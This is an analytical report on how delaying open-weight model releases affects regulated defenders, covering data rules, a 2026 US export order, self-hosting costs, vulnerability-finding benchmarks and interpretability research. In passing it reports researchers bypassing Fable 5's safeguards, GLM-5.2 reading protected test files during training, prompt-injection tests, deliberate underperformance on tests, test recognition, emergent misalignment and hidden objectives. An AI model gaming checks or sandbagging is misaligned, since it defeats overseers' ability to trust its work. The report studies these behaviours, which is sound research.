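A cybersecurity clause in most Pentagon contracts applies to contractors that use an outside cloud service for controlled but unclassified defence information. The service must meet FedRAMP Moderate, a government security standard, or an equivalent, and the provider must help with reporting and investigating breaches. Contractors therefore can't simply use the newest hosted model on general sale for this information. Separate export rules forbid sharing technical data about weapons with foreigners.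 They exempt data that stays encrypted from sender to recipient, but the exemption doesn't cover use of a hosted model, which has to process the text unencrypted.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation send personal data to an outside company under contract if that company offers sufficient guarantees and acts only on the organisation's instructions. Health data needs a further justification. If the data leaves the European Economic Area, the organisation needs an extra legal basis, such as a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, or standard contract terms backed by a check of local law.

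The Commission made such a decision in 2023 for American companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025, but the Court of Justice had struck down both its predecessors. Countries may also add their own conditions. France, for example, requires companies that host patient records to hold a special certificate.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It does not ban foreign technology suppliers or hosted models, but the firm stays fully responsible for what it outsources, must keep a register of its contracts, and must know where the supplier processes its data. If the service supports an important function, the contract must give the firm and its supervisors the right to inspect the supplier, and the firm needs a tested plan for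 leaving. It must also consider whether it relies too much on one supplier.

| Rule | What it forbids | What it allows | Stricter choice that it doesn't require |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA (US health) | Giving a supplier identifiable patient data without a protective contract | Hosted models under contract, or data without identifiers | Blocking every outside AI tool |
| Pentagon contract clause | Putting controlled defence information on a cloud service below the set standard | Services that meet the standard and help with breaches | Keeping all such work on the contractor's own machines |
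| GDPR (EU personal data) | Outsourcing without a proper contract, or sending data abroad without a legal basis | Hosted models under contract, including many American ones | Using only European providers |
| DORA (EU finance) | Outsourcing without the required terms, checks and records | Hosted models with inspection rights and an exit plan | Refusing any supplier from outside the EU |

Meeting the conditions still takes time and money. A large bank has lawyers and a purchasing department that can negotiate inspection rights. A small firm usually gets the provider's standard terms, which may not include those rights. The contract also helps only if the organisation signs it before an incident.

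A provider's terms can also rule out a use that the rules permit. With Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a policy of keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of the four sets of rules forbids this outright, but a hospital whose own policy requires suppliers to store nothing could not use Fable 5 on those terms. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic added new privacy safeguards for business customers in September. These may have eased the problem.

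### Where the servers are

The legal position is different for models hosted in China, where several of the strongest open models come from. The European Commission has made no adequacy decision for China. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data without proof that it had protection equivalent to the EU's. A European hospital that sent patient records to a Chinese provider would be taking a serious legal risk.

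American law is stricter still. Since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has restricted contracts that give Chinese companies access to health data on more than 10,000 Americans. The customer has to meet security requirements meant to stop the supplier from reading identifiable records, which makes a hosted model of little use for working with those records.

When Moonshot AI or Z.ai publishes a model's weights, this obstacle mostly goes away. The hospital can run the model itself or pay an American or European company to host it under an ordinary contract. So even institutions that will never own the hardware may be unable to use a model lawfully until its weights are published.

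Some Europeans extend the same caution to American providers. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities order an American company to hand over data it holds, wherever the servers are. Data sovereignty therefore depends on who controls the provider as well as where the data is stored. French authorities want some sensitive government data kept on cloud services with a security qualification called SecNumCloud, whose conditions include limits on non-EU ownership.

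### Clients and evidence

Security companies mostly handle other people's data. A firm that tests a client's network or investigates a break-in there has usually signed a confidentiality agreement, which may forbid it to pass anything to a third party. Under the GDPR, a firm that processes personal data for a client needs the client's authorisation before it brings in another processor, and a hosted model's provider would normally count as one. HIPAA requires a similar chain of contracts. The firm can ask for permission in advance, and many clients will give it, but it has to ask each client separately.

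After a breach, a Pentagon contractor has to report it within 72 hours and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. These requirements don't stop the contractor from analysing a copy on a hosted model. But investigators often want as few people as possible to see the material, because a leak might warn the intruder, identify a suspect or expose the victim to lawsuits. Lawyers may also fear that sharing the analysis with an outside company would make it easier for the other side in a lawsuit to demand it. These concerns don't amount to a general ban on hosted models, and a lawyer can weigh them case by case.

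### How many institutions this affects

There seems to be no sound figure for the share of security teams or regulated institutions that can't use hosted models. In *What Mythos Really Changes for Cybersecurity Vendors*, Alexander Gostev, a technology expert at the Russian security company Kaspersky, names banks, telecoms companies, critical infrastructure and the public sector as customers that require products they can run on their own premises. He doesn't estimate how many have this requirement or say whether it comes from the law. Kaspersky sells security software to such customers, so it has a reason to stress the demand.

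Two published surveys measured company policy on generative AI, but neither can show how many of the organisations had a legal obligation to avoid it. Cisco's *2024 Data Privacy Benchmark Study* covered 2,600 privacy and security professionals in 12 countries, 27% of whom said that their organisation had banned generative AI, at least temporarily. BlackBerry reported in 2023 that 75% of 2,000 IT decision-makers worked for organisations that were introducing or considering bans on ChatGPT and similar tools, though "considering" a ban could mean many things. Both companies sell security products, and both surveys date from the first year or so of ChatGPT, when many firms hadn't yet bought business accounts.

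The missing number matters for the cost of a delay. In the earlier formula, *r* × (*C* − *O*), *r* is the share of jobs that the hosted model refuses. Suppose the team also can't send out the data for a share *s* of its jobs. If refusals are equally common among the rest, the formula becomes

(*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*) × (*C* − *O*)

With the earlier example's figures, a team that must keep the data for 40% of its jobs in-house completes about 12 fewer jobs per 100 during the delay, compared with 7 fewer for a team that can send everything out. Researchers could estimate *s* by asking teams what share of their work involves data they may not send out and which rule stops them, but not by asking only whether a company has banned ChatGPT.

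Gostev is fairly relaxed about the wait because he expects a capability that providers restrict today to run on a workstation within a year. He thinks suppliers of on-premise tools can plan around this "predictable delay". His forecast holds only while developers keep publishing weights. If the strongest open developers began to withhold theirs, his customers would wait longer and would no longer know how long.

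### European banks without Mythos

Banks in the euro area could not use Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 because Anthropic had not admitted them, not because of the rules on outsourcing. Several of the largest American banks had the model, though they are also heavily regulated. By May they were hurrying to fix scores of weaknesses that it had found, as Reuters reported in CNA's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks*.

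On 21 April, sources told Reuters that European banks would get access to Mythos within days or weeks (*Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*). The same day, Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, argued that all relevant institutions should have such technology, partly to avoid distorting competition (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). On 13 May, Frank Elderson, a senior supervisor at the European Central Bank (ECB), said that euro area banks still had no access. Japan's three largest banks were then about two weeks from getting it. British banks still could not use Mythos on 14 July, 12 weeks after the Reuters report (Seers, *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*).

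Becker (2026) reported in *EZB* that Elderson told the banks to look for weaknesses, including minor ones, with the AI tools they already had, and called the lack of access no excuse for inaction. The ECB also planned to ask American banks in Glasswing to share what they had learned with European ones, according to The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws*. OpenAI said it would offer GPT-5.5 to dozens of organisations in the EU, CPO Magazine noted. The banks could therefore get some of what they were missing by other routes, though lessons from another bank's systems don't reveal the flaws in their own.

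DORA requires large financial firms to undergo realistic attack tests, but ActuIA's *AI & Banks* points out that the regulation doesn't require supervisors to give them the tools for those tests. A supervisor can demand that a bank withstand attackers with Mythos-class models but has no power to supply one for the test.

Access for the EU's own cybersecurity agency, ENISA, took longer. The Commission confirmed on 1 June that Anthropic had offered it, but the two sides still had to settle the terms, including what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos*. Reports differ on whether ENISA then used the model. According to one account, it started in early June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesperson confirmed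 in September, more than three months after the offer, that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. The American government had complicated the talks in the meantime.

### The export directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered it under export-control law to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality as people used the models, so it switched both off for everyone. Its other models stayed on.

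The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It warned companies that the order could cover requests their software sent automatically, and that it also applied to foreign engineers working in American offices. If the provider had been able to check users' nationality, an American hospital might have kept access to the model but had to lock out the foreign members of its security team.

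The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to make it identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models on the same flaws and found that weaker ones, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could also identify them, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself in response to a report that threatened its business, though CAISI agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were very strong.

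Access came back in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users |
| 26 June | The government lets a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| By 10 September | ENISA is testing Mythos 5 |

Fortune (2026) reported that the 26 June permission covered a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over the other Glasswing members, including the foreign ones. Some early members kept part of their access. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that Cisco and Dragos, which protects industrial systems, kept Mythos Preview throughout, while the order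 cut off ENISA. The defenders who got access first, or never lost it, were mostly American.

Losing Fable 5 for 19 days probably did little harm to ordinary security teams abroad. Its safeguards already blocked most security work, and Opus 4.8, the model that takes over blocked requests, stayed available. The filter Anthropic then added to satisfy the government may have hurt them more, since the company admitted that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

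IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) described severe disruption to European research and reported a warning by Philippe Baptiste, France's research minister, about an American "kill switch". The disruption seems unlikely to have been that severe, since the models had been out for three days when Anthropic switched them off, and few laboratories can have come to rely on them. Baptiste's worry about a future shutdown is more reasonable, because a hospital that had built its incident response around a model for a year would lose much more in 19 days without it.

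Other providers' models could be restricted too. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers in late June at the government's request, and described the rules as ad hoc. Anthropic asked for a lasting and transparent process so that defenders could be certain of their access. *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, concluded instead that the EU should develop its own AI and rely less on single companies or non-European countries.

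Companies have begun to sell protection against this risk. SC Media reported that the Japanese company Sakana AI advertises its Fugu Ultra system as free of "the risk of export controls". The system divides work among several models and switches when one becomes unavailable, so losing any one model affects customers less, but they still depend on Sakana.

Downloaded weights are the only version of a model that no provider or government can switch off remotely. This is a reason to want them even where a hosted model is legal, better and cheaper, and the data isn't secret. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, four days after Anthropic switched off its models, and the order had no effect on anyone who downloaded them. A Chinese export licence could stop the next release from reaching Europe but couldn't remove copies already there.

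The same motive is a weaker argument against a short delay. An institution that wants a fallback may manage with an open model that is a few months old, if someone has set it up and tested it. The argument is stronger when the institution lacks the newest capabilities. When ENISA's access to Mythos 5 became public in September, anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for almost two weeks. If Z.ai had held the weights for another three months, a European agency would have had only the access that Anthropic and the US government agreed to give it.

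## What those institutions can run on their own machines

A hospital or agency that can't send its data to a public hosted service still has ways to get a capable model during the closed-only period. It can download older or smaller open weights, buy a closed model that the developer installs on an isolated system, or rent computing that keeps its data encrypted. How much a delay harms the institution depends on how good these substitutes are and whether it can run them. Most of these substitutes need accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models.

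| Substitute | Who supplies it | Who can get it | How far behind the newest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large open models | Z.ai, Moonshot AI, Mistral | Anyone with a large server | Roughly four to seven months |
| Small open models | Alibaba, Google | Anyone with a good laptop or one accelerator | Further, depending on the task |
| Closed models on isolated systems | Google, Microsoft, Anthropic | Governments and large customers | Depends on the contract (14 months for GPT-4) |
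| Encrypted computing | Cloud companies with recent Nvidia chips | Anyone allowed to use an outside cloud | The same as the model it runs |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete. That is within UK AISI's range for cyber skills. Security teams simulate long attacks to test their own networks. By the end of 2025, no publicly tested model had succeeded at one suite of these simulations. Closed models began to succeed early in 2026, and Kimi K3 followed that summer, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

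Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, but institutions that avoid Chinese software can use Mistral Large 4, a recent French model with a trillion parameters. iXBT's *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that it scored 51% on an index of how well models find, reproduce and fix flaws. Mistral warns that the safeguards on its hosted service don't come with the weights, so a hospital that runs the model has to add its own.

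Some developers will install a closed model in an environment that the customer's data never leaves. Google sells a version of Gemini that runs on servers in the customer's building and can work without an internet connection. In May 2024, 14 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft put the model on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies. Anthropic's Claude Gov models also refuse less often when the material is classified. A delay in open weights harms an agency with a contract like this very little. A smaller customer that got such a contract would probably have to spend as much on hardware as it would to run a large open model.

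Recent Nvidia chips can process data that stays encrypted everywhere outside the protected hardware, and can give the customer signed proof of which software is running. A hospital could rent these chips and run an open model on them without letting the cloud company read its logs. A closed developer could offer its newest model the same way, but its staff would then be unable to read conversations to investigate misuse. Both arrangements need a network connection, so neither helps an air-gapped plant. Researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server could defeat some of these protections, and the cloud company's staff have that access.

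### What the hardware costs

Suppose the hospital with the four-person security team wants a model on its own machines. What it can run depends mainly on memory, because the weights have to fit on the chips with room left for the work:

| Machine | Memory | What fits |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop, or one accelerator | 32 GB | Qwen3.6-35B, with 35 billion parameters |
| Server with eight Nvidia H200 chips | 1,128 GB | Kimi K2.6 (about 640 GB) or GLM-5.2 (roughly 750 GB) |
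| Server with eight Nvidia B300 chips | 2,304 GB | Kimi K3 (1,561 GB), with limited room for work |
| 64 B300 chips | 18,432 GB | Kimi K3 on the scale its developer recommends |

The laptop in the first row costs a few thousand dollars, and Nohl used one like it in *Beyond Fable* to review software for security flaws. The figure for Kimi K2.6 comes from Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* and is for a compressed copy. Compression stores each parameter in fewer bits, which cuts that model from about 2 TB to under 600 GB. The hospital can't shrink Kimi K3 the same way, because Moonshot AI trained it to run in compressed form and published it that way. Compressing it further would probably make it perform worse.

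A server with eight B200 chips has 1,536 GB of memory, 25 GB less than Kimi K3 needs just to load. Runpod, which rents out accelerators, got the model working on eight B300s. It charges $71.92 an hour for them, or about $630,000 for a year of continuous use, which is probably more than the hospital pays its security team. Buying a server like this would probably cost several hundred thousand dollars, plus the cost of power, cooling and staff to maintain it.

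Runpod's set-up handled 16 requests at a time, each up to 128,000 tokens long, although the model can take a million. This is plenty for four analysts asking questions but tight for a large group of agents working through an attacker's logs. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips for regular service, which would cost about $5 million a year at Runpod's hourly price. Hyperstack, another company that rents out chips, says the recommendation is for efficiency, because the model runs better when many chips share very fast connections. The hospital could therefore manage with eight, but with less capacity. NVIDIA's own set-ups for the model use between 16 and 48.

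The hospital could also rent a server only during an emergency. Five days of continuous use, about as long as the July intrusion at Hugging Face, would cost roughly $8,600. Runpod allows about an hour to download the weights and start the model. But the hospital's data would be on a rental company's machines, so the hospital would need a contract in place before the attack. A utility that has to keep the work on an isolated network can't rent a server.

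### From downloading a model to using it

Commey's main calculations assume that everyone can use a model as soon as its weights are released, but an extension allows for a delay before an actor can run it.

This changes who loses time to a delay. Suppose a developer announces a model and publishes its weights τ months later. An institution needs *p* months to buy and install the hardware, and starts when it hears the announcement. It can use the model after τ or *p* months, whichever is longer, so the delay itself costs it

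max(τ − *p*, 0)

A three-month delay in releasing weights doesn't slow down a hospital that takes nine months to buy a server, because the weights still arrive before the server. A bank that already has a suitable server loses the full three months, and so does a criminal group that can rent one in a day. Buyers can sometimes start before the weights are released. For example, Hyperstack reported Moonshot AI's hardware recommendation before the weights came out. But if the hospital's purchasing committee wants the model tested on the hospital's data before approving the money, the delay pushes the whole purchase back by three months.

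Well-funded attackers need the same chips at the same prices. They don't need a purchasing committee, a data protection contract or an audited server room, and they can pay with a stolen card or use somebody else's cloud account. They may also need the model for less time, since five days might be enough to build an exploit that works for months, while a hospital has to defend itself every day. A company that rents out chips can cut off a customer it suspects, but it sees much less than the provider of a hosted model, which can read every request.

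Kimi K3's licence doesn't favour defenders or attackers much. Moonshot AI's extra conditions for large commercial services don't apply to internal use, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A hospital can therefore run the model internally without a separate agreement, and a criminal would ignore the licence.

### How well open models find flaws

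The security company Semgrep has tested open and closed models on a common access-control flaw. For example, a patient portal might show test results at a web address that ends in the patient's number. If the portal doesn't check who is asking, anyone who changes the number can read another patient's results. The flaw is a missing check rather than a dangerous command that a search could find, so the model has to work out who should be allowed to see what.

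Semgrep gave the models real open-source applications whose flaws it already knew. It measured precision, the share of reported flaws that were real, and recall, the share of real flaws that the model found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In June, GLM-5.2 scored 39% with a simple prompt in Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), while the best Claude configuration, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, scored 37%. The post puts the cost of GLM-5.2 at about $0.17 per real flaw found. It sometimes gives Claude Code's score as 32%, which may be an average of Claude Code's two entries, 37% and 28%.

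The result got a lot of attention, but it came from a single run and doesn't hold up well. Semgrep ran the benchmark again in August, as Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) describes:

| Model | Weights | F1 in June | F1 in August | Share of flaws found in August | Cost per real flaw in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | not tested | 65.6% | 58.8% | $0.44 |
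| Kimi K3 | Open | not tested | 36.9% | 24.4% | $0.33 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 39% | 26.8% | 16.0% | $0.23 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open from 28 August | not tested | 23.8% | 13.9% | $0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 28% | 23.6% | 14.3% | $1.04 |

GLM-5.2's score fell by 12 points between the two runs, so its two-point lead in June means very little. Semgrep says results on this benchmark vary from run to run, and it planned to repeat the tests of both GLM models. This variation is too small to explain Opus 5's lead. GLM-5.2 is usually right when it reports a flaw, but it misses five out of six flaws.

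Running the cheaper model several times might catch more flaws. Semgrep's chief technology officer, Drew Dennison, told SC Media that "a cheap model run 10 times can beat an expensive one run once". If each run found a random 16% of the flaws, ten runs would find about 83%, but if the model misses the same flaws every time, the extra runs would mostly add false alarms. The August figures come from single runs, so they don't show which case is closer.

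### What a good harness adds

The harness made a bigger difference in June than the choice of model. Semgrep's own harness lists the places where an application accepts requests and points the model at them. Inside it, GPT-5.5 scored 61% and Opus 4.8 scored 53%, compared with 20% and 28% in ordinary coding agents. Semgrep sells this system, but Iozzo's separate comparison also found that the harness had a large effect, with a good one closing most of the gap between open models and Opus.

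Nohl tried a setup closer to what the hospital could afford. He ran Qwen3.6-35B on a laptop to review two applications, a financial dashboard of about 150 files and a voting system of about 85. A cloud model planned each review and wrote the final report, but it saw only details such as file names and the database structure, not the source code. The small model read the code and ran the usual scanning tools. Each review took less than 90 minutes.

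| Model | Findings in the financial dashboard | Findings in the voting system |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, on a laptop | 49 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in the cloud | 43 | 26 |
| GLM-5, in the cloud | 49 | 19 |

These are raw counts of unconfirmed flaws, so some of Qwen's lead could be false alarms. Qwen also rated at least one known flaw as more serious than the public catalogue does, and missed a bank identifier that GLM-5 traced through the code. Nohl says the laptop model is useful as part of a review, but does not claim that it equals Opus. Splitting the work into small steps raised Claude's count for the dashboard from 22 to 43 and GLM-5's from 28 to 54, before Nohl removed duplicates.

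Anthropic's Fable 5, which blocks most security work, planned these reviews without refusing. A bank with confidential code could therefore use a restricted hosted model for the planning and a small open one for the review, if its rules allow file names and system structure to leave its network. An air-gapped plant would need a local model for the planning too. Nohl thinks GLM-5 could do both jobs, except that it sometimes cited results from tools it had never run.

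Defenders have to fix flaws as well as find them, and open models may lag further behind at fixing them. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cyber skills but about six months behind overall. In a private test of rewriting small programs in another language, which takes skills similar to those needed to write a security fix, GLM-5.2 passed 42% of the hidden checks, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos Preview. Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.2 cheated on training tasks more than its predecessor did, for example by reading protected test files, so a person still has to check that its fixes work.

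A model that reads an intruder's files may also come across instructions planted to take control of it. CAISI tried 31 published attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. Under automated attacks that adapted to the model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models but not as long as the closed American ones.

### Finding flaws and building exploits

Pesoli and colleagues distinguish a suspected flaw, a confirmed flaw and a working exploit, because each takes different work and is useful to different people. Defenders often don't need the exploit, though it helps show which flaws are urgent.

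GLM-5.3 shows that a model can get much better at building exploits without getting better at finding a particular kind of flaw. In August it roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, and Z.ai reported that it more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploit tests. On Semgrep's test of finding missing access checks, it scored slightly below GLM-5.2. Z.ai's two-week delay therefore withheld a large gain from anyone who wanted to build exploits, including authorised testers, but apparently no gain from teams looking for missing access checks. Semgrep's test covers only one class of flaw, so it can't establish how the delay affected defenders in general, and Z.ai's own figures show GLM-5.3 doing well at finding other kinds.

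### What a delay costs these users

A self-hosting team loses the difference between the withheld model and the best one it can already run, for as long as the delay lasts. Mozilla's figures give a rough idea of the size. The length of task that open models can complete doubles about every 3.9 months. If every open developer delayed its releases by *d* months, a team would be using models that handle tasks 2^(−*d*/3.9) times as long as they otherwise would:

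| Delay | Tasks the best available open model can handle |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 8% shorter |
| Three months | 41% shorter |
| Six months | 66% shorter |

The table depends on the trend continuing and on nobody publishing early. It also overstates the loss on ordinary work. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, finds that open and closed models can both do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. Explaining a suspicious script takes an analyst much less time than that, though a long investigation can take more.

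Semgrep's August figures allow an estimate of how a delay would affect one job, finding access-control flaws. Suppose an open developer withholds a model as good as Opus 5 for six months. A group of hospitals runs Kimi K3 in the meantime, and its booking software contains 100 access-control flaws. Kimi K3 finds 24 of them, and the withheld model would have found 59. If the software's developers can fix ten flaws a month, they finish Kimi K3's list in the third month, and the delay leaves 35 more flaws open after six months. If they can fix only four a month, Kimi K3's list keeps them busy for the whole six months, and the delay doesn't reduce the number of flaws they fix. It might still make the software less safe, because a longer list would let them start with the worst flaws.

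A delay affects only institutions that could run the new model once its weights came out. A hospital with a laptop loses almost nothing when Moonshot AI holds back a 1,561 GB file it couldn't have used. It would lose more if developers also held back small models such as Qwen3.6-35B. Among self-hosting defenders, the delay falls mainly on those that already have large servers, such as banks, defence contractors and security companies. Government agencies with closed models on isolated systems lose less. A developer that published small models at once and delayed only the largest would spare most small teams. Criminals would still have to wait for the model best at building exploits, unless a small version could build them too. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 Flash, which could build exploits, before the larger model.

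## What interpretability and safety researchers lose without weights

Interpretability researchers need a model's weights because their experiments read or change what happens inside the model while it runs. Their reason differs from that of a hospital, which runs an open model on its own server to get answers without sending its data away. The researchers rarely have secret data, and a hosted model would often give them the same answers.

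Developers decide how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. Someone who sees only a model's text can record only how it behaved in the tests they thought of. Researchers hope that looking inside a model will explain its behaviour, and so help predict what it will do in untested situations. They worry most about a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

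### What researchers do with the weights

As a model reads text, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) examined seven open models, whose lists each had between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers. Most white-box experiments start from these activations.

A **probe** is a small classifier that looks for one piece of information in the activations. To build a lie detector, researchers collect replies that they know to be honest or false and record the activations *a* for each. They then choose weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

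*w* · *a* + *b*

is high for the lies and low for the honest replies. If the probe also works on new replies, the activations contain information about lying, even when the text looks innocent.

A **sparse autoencoder** needs no labels. It translates each list of activations into a much longer list of features, *f*, of which only a few are active at a time, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from them. If *â* is the rebuilt version, training minimises

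‖*a* − *â*‖² + *k* × (sum of *f*)

The first part penalises a poor copy, the second penalises using many features at once, and *k* sets the balance between them. When this works, a feature responds to something recognisable, such as a place name or a bug in a program, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it.

Both tools show that information is present, but the model may not use it. To test that, researchers **change the activations** and watch the output. One common method, steering, takes the average activations on texts that look like tests and subtracts the average on ordinary conversations. The difference, *v*, is a direction that should represent "this is a test". Researchers then add some multiple *m* of it while the model runs:

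*a*′ = *a* + *m* × *v*

If the model behaves differently, and adding unrelated directions has less effect, the model was probably using that information.

**Fine-tuning** trains the model further on chosen examples to see how its behaviour changes. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes an experiment with models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Training on a single correct example restored the hidden ability in all of them. It also improved some models that had not been underperforming deliberately, one by 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions, so a higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model had been.

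A text-only account allows weaker versions of some of these experiments:

| Experiment | What it needs | Nearest text-only equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations for each text | Judging the replies themselves |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations for a very large amount of text | None |
| Steering | Changing activations partway through | Changing the prompt |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or permission to train | The provider's fine-tuning service, if it sells one |

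The last row matters because fine-tuning doesn't always require weights. In early 2025, researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o, a closed model, on code with hidden security flaws, and it began giving hostile answers on unrelated subjects. They called this *emergent misalignment*, and there are now many papers on it, including *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Outsiders found the effect without weights, but they had to reproduce it in open models to study what had changed inside the model, because only OpenAI could look inside GPT-4o.

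### How much the inside view adds

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how much lie detection improves with more access to a model. It trained lie detectors on four open models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Some detectors got only the text of a reply, some also got the probabilities the model gave to its words, and others got activations from one or more layers. Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

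With 3,000 example replies and no activations, the detectors averaged 0.90. With the activations of a single layer, they reached 0.92 with 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Adding one layer's activations therefore helped more than using thirty times as many examples. Nearly all of the gain came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A provider could supply most of the benefit by exposing only that layer's activations.

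However, the detectors mostly learned to recognise the kind of lie they were trained on, in which an instruction told the model to deceive. When Goyal and colleagues tried them on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows something dangerous, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the scores for two of the models were slightly below 0.5. More data sometimes made this worse. An outside researcher with full access to a new model could still build a detector that misses the lies that matter.

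The value of deeper access also depends on what the auditor is testing. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that cheats an auditor by returning the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final yes-or-no answer could do no better than chance, however many queries they made, and each of several deeper levels of access helped. For measuring whether a classifier treats two groups equally, extra queries helped much more than deeper access, because such unfairness shows up in the answers.

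Sometimes the text-only method is better. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a marker more often when a prompt looks like a test. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying the scenario was not a test brought the rate close to zero on every dataset. Steering the activations worked less well.

In an earlier contest between auditing teams, a team with a model's weights and training data found an objective that the model's makers had hidden in it, while a team with text-only access did not. This result is often cited in favour of white-box access, but open weights usually come without the training data, so publishing the weights would not have put outsiders in the winning team's position.

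### How far published research depends on open models

No count seems to exist for safety research alone. Three broader counts give a rough idea.

*Modelpedia* (2026) collected 1,026 findings about existing models from papers accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024 and 2025. It classified each finding as observational (describing a pattern), correlational (comparing measurements), or interventional (changing something inside the model and recording the result). Closed models had almost no interventional findings. The catalogue covers all of AI research, and a language model extracted the findings from papers selected as most likely to contain them, so the contrast between open and closed models is more reliable than the exact shares.

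*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) counted the models used in 157,446 scientific papers from January 2023 to June 2026. In the first half of 2026, 87.2% of papers that used several model families used at least one open family, and 44.0% of papers that used a single family used an open one. Most of these papers are not about safety, and many of the researchers could have done the same work with a hosted model.

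In Dunivin's data, Alibaba's Qwen models appeared in 62.1% of the papers that used several model families, while the share using Meta's Llama fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in 2026. A Chinese export licence requirement that delayed Qwen releases would therefore affect a lot of comparative research. It would have less effect on single-model studies outside China. Dunivin estimates that 9.2% of single-model studies with no visible link to China used a Chinese open model and 18.5% used another open model.

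The third count concerns how capable the models used in interpretability research were. World Wide's *NDIF* describes a survey of 184 studies that found a 40% gap on a general knowledge test between the models researchers commonly analysed and the best systems of the time. *NNsight and NDIF*, by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, shows that the commonly analysed models also lagged well behind the best open ones. Researchers could already download Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, but many lacked the computing power and engineering skill to experiment on it.

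### What outsiders found in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent example of work that needed open weights is research on whether models recognise when they are being tested. In 2026, UK AISI researchers found that GLM-5, an open model with about 750 billion parameters, behaved differently when it seemed to recognise a safety test. *vLLM-Lens*, which describes the institute's tool for white-box work on very large models, reports that they also found signs of test recognition in Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, but not in smaller models. UK AISI reported its GLM-5 result about a month after the model came out.

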